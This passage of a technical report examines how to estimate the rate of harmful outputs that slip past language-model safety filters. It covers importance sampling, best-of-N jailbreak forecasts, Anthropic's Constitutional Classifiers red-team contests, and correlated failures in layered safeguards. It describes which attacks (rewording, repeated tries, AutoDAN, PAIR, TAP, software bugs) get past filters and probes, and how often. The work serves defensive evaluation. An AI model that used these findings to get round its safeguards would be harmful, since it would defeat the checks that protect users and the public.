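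User reports cannot replace sampling. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports, and they note that people do not report content they were looking for.

### Sampling a filter's releases

A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so v = 1 and the sampling weight depends only on the filter's score. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes weighted sampling among several ways to estimate how often language models for code fail.

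A simpler version, much like two-phase labelling with a judge, divides the released outputs into groups by score and samples each group separately. Wei (2023) found in simulations that this kind of stratified sampling can efficiently estimate the recall of content moderation, and applied it to part of Reddit. For a filter with 1% of its releases just below the threshold and 99% at low scores, the estimated residual rate is

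ρ = 0.01 · x₁/n₁ + 0.99 · x₂/n₂

where x₁ of n₁ labelled outputs near the threshold are harmful, and x₂ of n₂ low-scoring ones.

Suppose the filter has released a million outputs, 50 of them harmful. Forty of the harmful outputs are among the 10,000 that scored near the threshold, and the other 10 are scattered among the 990,000 that scored low. The operator can label 20,000 outputs.

| | Random sample | Steered sample |
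|---|---|---|
| Labels near the threshold | about 200 | 10,000 |
| Labels on low-scoring outputs | about 19,800 | 10,000 |
| Harmful outputs found, on average | 1 | 40 |
| Standard error, per million releases | 50 | 31 |

Steering gives a better estimate and 40 examples of what the filter misses, but a worse upper bound. A random sample with one harmful output has a 95% upper bound of 237 per million. In the steered sample, the operator has labelled every output near the threshold and found exactly 40 harmful ones. If the 10,000 low-scoring labels include no harmful outputs, which happens about 90% of the time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.99 × 3/10,000, or 297 per million, for the low-scoring outputs. Adding the 40 found near the threshold raises the bound to 337 per million, or about 1 in 3,000.

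With n clean labels from the low-scoring outputs, the upper bound on the residual rate can't fall below about 0.99 × 3/n, even if the riskiest 1% of outputs, those near the threshold, are all known to be harmless. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 then takes about 59,400 labels from the low-scoring outputs, only 1% fewer than the 60,000 needed from a random sample of all releases.

The usual interval formulas can hide this. If no harm is found in the steered sample's low-scoring group, that group's estimated variance is zero, so the standard 95% interval would run from 40 to 40 per million, although the true rate is 50. Pinterest's large samples make this less of a problem for common violations, but a filter's operator needs the exact bound for any group in which nobody finds harm.

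When harmful outputs are rare, an audit needs many labels no matter how it chooses which outputs to review. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by supposing that m harmful outputs are placed at random among N released ones. A reviewer who reads T of the N outputs has at most an mT/N chance of finding a harmful one. If the reviewer finds none, the labels are the same as if all N were harmless, so the audit must reach the same verdict. An audit that always passes a harmless batch, but passes a batch with m harmful outputs at most 5% of the time, therefore needs at least 0.95 · N/m labels on average.

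If 50 of 990,000 outputs are harmful, simple random sampling needs about 57,600 labels. Even an audit that uses earlier labels to choose each output needs at least about 18,800, a saving of at most about two thirds. Doing better requires an assumption about where the harm is, such as that outputs with very low scores are almost never harmful. Judges such as Jev confidently miss some harmful outputs, so this assumption has little support.

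Copying Pinterest's weights could therefore leave the low-scoring outputs almost unexamined. If the riskiest 1% of outputs score 0.1 and the rest score 0.0001, with c close to zero, about 91% of the draws go to that 1%. That leaves only about 1,800 of 20,000 labels for the other 99%, and even if none of those 1,800 outputs is harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate in that group is no better than 1 in 600. A larger c would spread the labels more evenly. The operator could also draw half the sample uniformly from all releases, so that no output counts for more than twice what it would in a plain random sample.

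Monitoring is also harder when harmful outputs are as rare as they are after filtering. By Pinterest's formula, detecting a 5% change from 10,000 labels a day would require about 900 violations in each daily sample. At a residual rate of 1 in 20,000, each sample would contain only five or six, even with an elevenfold increase in its harmful share. An operator comparing one week with another could reliably detect only a change of about two thirds or more.

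The operator can get a tighter upper bound by pooling days. Labelling 2,000 random releases a day gives 60,000 in a month, enough to show an average rate below 1 in 20,000 if none is harmful. A brief surge could still go unnoticed. If the rate rose to 1 in 1,000 for one day, there would be a 14% chance that the day's sample contained no harmful releases, or 37% if it rose to 1 in 2,000. The operator also has to restart the count after any change to the filter or the generator.

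## Estimating the chance of very rare harmful outputs

Sampling live traffic can find only the harm that a model has already produced. Before release, a developer can send a model the same query many times and count the harmful answers to estimate the base rate for that query. This rate can be very low but not zero.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful queries, such as a request for help with a deceptive email. None of the queries used tricks to get around safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each query once, picking the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0% of the queries got at least one harmful answer. Even for Olmo-3-7B, which did best of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

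Harmful answers can be rare despite the 74.0%, because a query that gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 tries. Counting harmful answers is a slow way to measure such a rate, since it takes about a million answers per query to get the standard error down to a tenth of the rate.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it collects them from a related model that often answers harmfully, then corrects for the difference between the two models. It takes four steps:

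1. Draw k answers to the query from the altered model.
2. Have a judge label each answer y, with h = 1 for harmful and h = 0 for harmless.
3. Give each harmful answer the weight P(y)/Q(y), where P(y) is its probability under the original model and Q(y) its probability under the altered one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

The estimated base rate for the query is therefore

(1/k) Σ h · P(y)/Q(y)

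As in Pinterest's estimate, dividing by the probability of drawing each item keeps the result right on average.

Suppose a query has only three possible answers, and the developer draws 500 from the altered model.

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected number in 500 | Adds to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 60% | not counted | 300 | 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 30% | 0.00027 | 150 | 0.008% |
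| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.002% |

The estimated rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 6% of that figure. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers, and matching the estimate's precision would take a sample of about 3.3 million.

Real gains are much smaller, because real models have countless possible answers and the weights vary far more. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for rates that low, because they checked their estimates against 10,000 plainly sampled answers per query, which would contain only one harmful answer on average. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with any true rate from about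 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. They also left out queries for which the plain sample contained no harmful answers.

The ideal altered model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model gives them. Every weight would then equal the true rate, so a single answer would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can build that model without already knowing the true rate, so Angell and colleagues made versions of each model that refuse less often, and used a tenth of the queries to choose the version closest to the ideal. The alteration should be strong enough to produce many harmful answers, but not so strong that it produces ones the original would hardly ever write. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so people who can only query the model can't use it.

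### Adding a filter

To measure what gets past a safety filter, the developer counts only answers that are both harmful and released. In the formula, h is 1 only if the judge labels the answer harmful and the filter's score is at or below the threshold. The formula then estimates the pass-through rate for that query. If the filter in the example always blocked answer A and always released answer B, the estimate would be 50 × 0.0002 / 500, or 2 in 100,000.

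The altered model should be chosen for the new event, a harmful answer that passes the filter. If a filter misses 1% of harmful answers at random, only about two of the 200 harmful answers in the sample would pass, too few for a precise estimate. The best altered model would write the kind of harmful answer that the filter misses.

Raising the threshold later can also cause errors, because the filter then releases more answers, and the old altered model may seldom produce the newly released ones. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested a similar change by widening their definition of a toxic story until the true rate was about 6.6 times as high. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low when it reused the samples collected under the narrow definition.

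### Huge weights, missing harm and false alarms

Suppose the example also has a third harmful answer, C, which both models give one time in 10,000. Its weight is 1, thousands of times that of A or B, and the true rate is now 2 in 10,000. In 95% of samples, C does not appear and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the other 5%, C usually appears once and adds 1/500, which raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. The estimates average to the true rate over many samples, but hardly any single estimate is close to it. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because it is still calculated as 6% whenever C is absent.

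If the altered model never produces C, the estimate stays at half the true rate however many answers the developer draws. Angell and colleagues guard against this by mixing the two models' probabilities at every word, so that the altered model can produce anything the original can. This works less well for long answers because, with an equal mix, each word can double the weight, so a 20-word answer can have a weight of about a million. They therefore also switch to the original model after the first few words. If they switch after five, no weight can exceed 32.

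Judge errors are more damaging here than in ordinary sampling. In the example, a refusal has a weight of about 1.7, so wrongly labelling one as harmful would add 33 in 10,000 to the estimate, more than 30 times the true rate. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of making at least one such mistake on the 300 refusals. Correcting for the judge's errors would require knowing its false-alarm rate to well within 1 in 10,000, so having a person reread every flagged answer with a large weight is more practical.

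False alarms also cast some doubt on the 74.0%. A judge that wrongly flagged 1.35 in 10,000 harmless answers would produce that figure even if Llama-3.1-8B never answered harmfully. The 17.9% share for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge did better than this. If false alarms were equally likely on every query, that share would limit them to about 0.2 in 10,000, at least on that model's answers.

### A test by other researchers

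Liu and colleagues also ran the method on three types of harmful query to Llama-3.1-8B, for which the true rates of harmful answers were about 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. With 1,024 samples per run, the average of five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Each run's estimate had the precision that one to six equally weighted harmful answers would give.

These results are weaker evidence about importance sampling than they appear. The altered model's main purpose was to give harmful answers more often than the original, but for two of the three types it gave them less often. Five plain samples of the same size would typically have been off by only about 9%, 7% and 28%. The test does show that importance sampling depends heavily on finding a good alteration, and that a developer should check how often the altered model answers harmfully before trusting the estimate.

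Liu and colleagues propose a method that uses the original model unaltered. The model writes many answers at once, pausing at intervals so that a program can group the partial answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful. The program copies some answers in the likelier groups and drops some in the others, then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. It is right on average however badly the program groups the answers, and the samples remain usable if the definition of harm changes. On the three types of query, the method's errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, no clear improvement on plain sampling. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

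### Testing a model from outside

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. Its program, RareTrap, builds 1,000 random prompts and scores how extreme each answer is. It keeps the tenth of the prompts with the most extreme answers, and the least extreme of those answers sets a cutoff. It then makes small random changes to the kept prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer still meets the cutoff. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it repeats the process with a higher cutoff, so each round reaches behaviour about ten times rarer.

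One experiment estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives answers of at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The first three cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. After three rounds, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens. With a factor of 0.1 for each round, the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such answer.

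The estimate applies only to RareTrap's artificial prompts. A small language model determines which prompts are likely, and replacing it changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say the figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

The experiments tested for over-long and repetitive answers, not harmful content. The method reaches rare behaviour through milder versions of it, so applying it to harmful content would require a graded score for harm. The filter's own score is the obvious choice, but it would steer the search away from harmful outputs that the filter confidently rates as safe.

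### Adding up harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues directly calculate a lower bound on the probability that a model answers a query harmfully. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a branching tree, and the probability of each text is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Their program explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of those that do. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the sum is certain to be a lower bound, provided the harmfulness labels are right.

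For a query about robbing a bank, generating 1,000 tokens with Llama 3.2 3B gave a lower bound of 1.3 in a million on the chance of a harmful answer, at the best settings. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found nothing harmful, which gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 10%. The true rate could therefore lie anywhere from 1.3 in a million to 10%, a 75,000-fold range. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so those bounds are on the chance that a term appears, not on the chance of harm as a person would judge it.

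The tree could in principle give an upper bound too, by subtracting the probability of every complete harmless answer from 1. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the program would have to list harmless answers that together make up 99.99% of the probability. This is impractical for answers of ordinary length, because each one is so unlikely that the program would have to list too many of them.

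### Forecasting from the worst queries

A precise rate for one query gives little idea of how the model will behave on millions of others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst query in a much larger deployment will be. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples.

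They first measure the chance p that each test query draws the harmful output. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The points often lie close to a straight line, and extending that line gives estimated scores for rarer queries. On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor for the query most likely to draw the harmful output.

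For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces harmful outputs at a rate of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 at a rate of 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000, for the worst query in 10,000. Applying it once more gives about 4 in 10,000 for the worst query in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The forecast has no measure of uncertainty and assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source.

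Even when that assumption holds, the forecast can be badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One cause they identify is that the test can miss a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 1,000 is of a particularly dangerous kind, a test of 250 prompts has a 78% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 2,050 will contain about two. When the test contains none, the line reflects only the milder prompts.

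They propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line. For a small model, this cut the squared forecast error on toxic prompts by a median factor of 3.3. The training needs a large set of prompts that already includes the rare kinds, so it offers less protection against kinds nobody has collected.

Angell and colleagues avoid the straight line. If a share F of test queries have a harmful rate no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the limit is

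1 − Fⁿ

The test used 25 rewordings of each query and predicted the results for 70% of the rewordings from a random 30%. The predictions were close, but rewordings of the same query appeared on both sides of the split, so the test covered new wordings more than new subjects. Without extrapolation, the formula also assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one in the test.

### Estimates and bounds

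Showing that harmful outputs are rarer than some limit requires an upper bound on their probability, because an estimate can be too low and a lower bound can only show that a model is unsafe.

| Method | What the result covers | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | the queries or traffic sampled | upper and lower bounds |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | one query | estimate |
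| Copying promising answers (Liu and colleagues) | one query | estimate |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | artificial prompts | estimate |
| Adding up harmful answers (Nazeri and colleagues) | one query | lower bound |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | future queries from the same source | estimate |

One twentieth of an importance-sampling estimate is a 95% lower bound on the true rate, however much the weights vary. This is because the estimate is never negative and equals the true rate on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. If the judge's labels are correct, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 95% lower bound of 1 in 200,000.

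The altered model offers no such shortcut for the upper bound, because it might never produce some kinds of harm. Suppose the developer takes one answer in ten from the original model as a precaution. In a sample of 500, only the 50 or so answers from the original model could reveal harm that the altered model never produces. If all 50 are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the rate of such harm. The bound would be 0.6% if all 500 answers came from the original model and were harmless, so sampling from the altered model makes the estimate more precise but loosens the upper bound.

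Plain sampling requires about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful, to show that the rate of harmful answers to one query is below 1 in 10,000. For 313 queries, that is 9.4 million answers. A developer can generate that many, but a judge would have to label them with almost no false alarms.

### Repeated tries

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each try has the same probability p of drawing a harmful answer that the filter releases, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

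1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

At the 2 in 100,000 from the filter example, the chance is 2% after 1,000 tries, 18% after 10,000 and 86% after 100,000.

This formula doesn't work with an average rate when the rate varies between queries. Suppose the average rate is 1%. If every query has that rate, 100 tries per query succeed on 63% of the queries. If one query in ten has a rate of 10% and the others have a rate of zero, 100 tries per query succeed on only 10%, and further tries add almost nothing.

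Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of queries on which at least one of N tries succeeds is then approximately

1 − C/N^α

where C and α depend on how the rates are spread. A small α means that many queries have rates close to zero, so the share grows slowly. If the share after n tries is Sₙ, the forecast for N tries is

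1 − (1 − Sₙ)(n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of queries have succumbed after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84% will have succumbed after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful queries with three attack methods, two models and two judges. When they used 100 tries per query to forecast the results of 1,000, the forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Forecasts from applying the simple formula to each query's observed rate were off by 12.04 points, because the formula treats a query with no successes in 100 tries as one that can never succeed. A query with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

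The statistical model behind these forecasts may not hold when a filter is used. The formula predicts that every query eventually produces a harmful answer, but if the filter blocks every harmful answer to some queries, the rate for those queries is exactly zero. The judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, false alarms alone would make 63% of queries look successful after 1,000 tries. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate after 1,000 tries was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other.

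Attackers can also reword a query between tries, which can help them more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues estimated the rate of harmful answers for every rewording of their queries and found that ordinary paraphrases could raise it by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 0.02% to 45%. In a check on 100 queries to Llama-3.1-8B, 100 tries with the original wording produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the queries. The same number of tries with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings did so for 61%.

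## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Attackers can reword a request as often as they like, so some developers pay testers to do the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run several contests in which testers try to get past its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant mainly to stop the models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

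The first version of Constitutional Classifiers checked users' requests and the model's replies separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works in three steps:

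1. A probe reads the model's internal activations as it writes and scores every exchange.
2. If the score passes a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.
3. The system adds the two log-odds scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the total is high enough.

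The researchers ran the system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which usually means new software scores real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of every million exchanges, about 945,000 went no further than the probe, 54,500 were escalated to the second classifier and passed, and 500 were flagged.

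### A budget for refusals

Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds with WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations. For the first two systems they tested, they chose thresholds at which the classifiers refused 0.1% of those conversations. They used the same refusal limit to compare possible parts of the final system. The comparison is fair because every candidate may refuse equally often, and the best candidate is the one that stops the most attacks. But the limit doesn't set a target for the miss rate.

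They made one exception, in an intermediate system whose first stage was a small classifier. They set that stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal attack tests. At that threshold, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

A refusal rate doesn't reveal the residual rate, because the share of traffic a filter refuses is

π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α

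and many combinations of base rate, miss rate and false-alarm rate give the same total. All three rows below describe a filter that refuses 500 exchanges in a million.

| Harmful exchanges | Harmful, refused | Harmful, released | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 491 |
| 600 | 300 | 300 | 200 |

The refusal rate implies that harm the filter caught makes up at most 0.05% of traffic and that the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. Neither figure limits the harm that the filter missed. Shire and Kim note that a change in the refusal rate is just as ambiguous unless the operator knows how the base rate and the sensitivity have changed.

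Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference is probably small for users, but an estimate of the remaining harm depends on how many of the 500 refusals were correct, and finding out would require labeling them.

Anthropic also reports that the final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, which was 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of that older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system's rate is 32% lower than that. The two systems they built in between refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one.

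With the same threshold, a system can also refuse different shares of two collections of ordinary chats. The first two systems were both calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic the first refused 0.073% and the second 0.038%.

An average refusal rate can also hide which users the filter refuses. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If such requests made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, a system with a 0.05% refusal rate would refuse 5% of them.

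### One vulnerability in 198,000 queries

To measure what the classifiers missed, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for attacks. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from an unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the answers it produced for more than five of the eight questions scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

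The table gives the results for the four systems. The intervals are calculated here from the paper's counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
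| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For a count of x, the upper limit is the average μ that solves

Σ (from k = 0 to x) e^(−μ) μᵏ/k! = 0.025

and the lower limit is the average at which x or more events would have a probability of 0.025. For one vulnerability, the upper equation is e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives 5.57. The lower one is 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives 0.025. Dividing both by 198,000 gives the last row.

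The production system has the lowest rate, but its interval overlaps the oldest system's almost completely. A direct comparison is also inconclusive. The two contests produced 14 vulnerabilities, and the production system received 22% of their queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the production system would have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. If the measured rates are correct, reliably detecting the difference would take roughly a million queries against each system.

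Attacks that got answers to all eight questions, called universal jailbreaks, were even rarer. Testers found four against the oldest system, one against the single exchange classifier and none against the other two. If the oldest and newest systems yielded universal jailbreaks at the same rate per query, there would be a 37% chance that all four were found in the oldest system's contest. Experts using automated tools outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, so its count of zero is partly due to who tested it.

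The time needed to find a vulnerability is harder to compare. The only vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest discovery in any other system. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if every vulnerability is equally hard to find. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution, the fastest of 13 would take, on average, one thirteenth of the mean time. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query as their main measure because the other measures depend more on how much testing took place.

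### Why the queries are not independent

The Poisson intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every query as an independent chance of success. In the production system's contest, testers sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. At that pace, many must have been small variations on an earlier query. A tester can send thousands of queries based on an idea that has almost no chance of working, and may find several vulnerabilities from a single good idea.

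If the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system came from four testers, each of whom found about three versions of one weakness, there would be four independent discoveries, and the interval would widen from 1.0–3.2 per 100,000 queries to about 0.5–4.8. An analyst with the records could instead resample whole testers, keeping each tester's queries together.

The query counts also depend on the contest's rules. The researchers counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who had joined for other reasons. This could also leave out a skilled tester who rarely triggered a refusal. For the last two systems, they stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions to practise on. Practice should make attacks easier to find, but removing the credit limit could lower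 the number of attacks found per query even if the filter had not improved.

The systems also guarded different models. The oldest protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

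Even if the queries were independent and the rules identical, the 0.5 per 100,000 would not be a rate of harm in use, because it counts methods of attack rather than harmful outputs. An attack that extracts five harmful answers is not counted, because the definition requires at least six. An attack that extracts six counts once, but attackers can then reuse it on other questions for as long as it works. Nearly everyone in the contest was also attacking, whereas the share of attacks in production traffic is unknown. The figure could therefore be far above or far below the residual rate of harmful outputs.

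Some harmful answers that get past the classifiers may be less useful than an unguarded model's, because attacks can make the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of a kind that the older classifiers had missed. One attack lowered the score less than the other, which suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

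### Screening in series

When either of two filters in series can block an output alone, a harmful output gets through only if both miss it. If each filter misses 1% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, together they would miss 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic's probe, however, only decides which exchanges the second classifier sees. A harmful exchange gets out if the probe fails to escalate it, or if it escalates the exchange and the final score is still too low. The overall miss rate is

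β₁ + (1 − β₁)β₂

where β₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate, and β₂ is the share of escalated harmful ones that the system then releases. With 1% for the first and 5% for the second, the total is 5.95%. The system can never miss less than its probe does, which is why the probe needs a low threshold.

In return, the cascade uses little compute and refuses few exchanges. About 0.9% of the escalated exchanges end in a refusal. In the earlier two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated a tenth of traffic. The average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what running the second classifier on everything would take. A probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the model has already computed, so the average falls to about 5.5%, the share of exchanges that the second classifier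 reads. That is about an eighth of 43%, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

Independence still matters in the last step, where the probe's score can make up for the classifier's mistakes. On red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than two external classifiers of different sizes had with each other. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the scores of the two external classifiers.

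This supports combining different kinds of classifier, but it doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates. The correlation is lower but not zero, and it describes how the classifiers rank all the exchanges, while the combined miss rate depends on the few harmful ones that both score too low. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which overstates how well the combinations work, although equal weights for the probe and the Haiku classifier did nearly as well.

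Some failures affect every stage at once. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. If a bug let 1 harmful exchange in 1,000 skip both stages, the miss rate would be at least 0.1% no matter how good the classifiers were.

### How much correlated errors cost

For two filters that can each block alone, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that both miss the same input as

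β₁β₂ + r√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂))

where r is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 1% and r is 0.1, together they miss 0.11%, which is 11 times the figure for independent filters. With r at 0.5, they miss 0.5%, and the second filter only halves the harm. Small correlations matter more when both filters are good, because the product β₁β₂ is then so small.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides data for checking the independence assumption. The researchers sent 417 harmful requests through whole pipelines, in which a filter checks the request and then the reply. The pass rate is the share of harmful requests that neither check flags. The table covers three attack programs that succeeded on 94% to 98% of requests to the model Mistral-7B when it had no filter. The product column gives the two checks' separate miss rates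 multiplied together.

| Attack | Filter | Missed in request | Missed in reply | Product | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | OpenAI moderation | 51% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| AutoDAN | Llama Guard | 33% | 19% | 6% | 13% |
| PAIR | OpenAI moderation | 27% | 22% | 6% | 18% |
| PAIR | Llama Guard | 13% | 24% | 3% | 9% |
| TAP | OpenAI moderation | 29% | 66% | 19% | 28% |
| TAP | Llama Guard | 13% | 31% | 4% | 8% |

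The measured pass rate is 1.4 to 3 times the product in every row. The same filter makes both checks, so some overlap is unsurprising.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tested can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies may have overstated the danger by testing models without filters. But an operator has to choose a filter before knowing which attack it will face. One attack on Llama 3.1 always got past GradSafe but never PromptGuard.

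Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven different safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B and tested each against attacks tailored to it, using 100 harmful requests. Without any safeguard, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model cut this to 3%, but none of the other six brought it below 65%. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the computing budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time.

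The correlation between two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs that included the guard model. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, so the shared failures may have little to do with the safeguards. Some requests are easier to get answered, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation.

These correlations can't serve as r in the formula, because the attacker wrote a new prompt for each safeguard and the formula requires both safeguards to judge the same text. Only attacking the assembled stack directly tests what an operator faces. Wherever the data were precise enough to compare, the stack let through more than the separately measured rates implied. It also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% implied by the separate rates.

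Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, a probe on one middle layer of Vicuna blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the 100 attack prompts. This result may not apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer and did well against recorded attacks, but it shows that reading activations is not enough by itself to stop attacks.

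The model's own refusals are another layer, and a filter may mostly duplicate them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of a set of harmful requests. Shifting its activations in a direction associated with explicit wording raised the rate to 91%, while random shifts of the same size left it between 26% and 28%. This was one experiment on one guard model, but a filter that reacts to blunt wording will add least where the model also fails to recognise a request as harmful.

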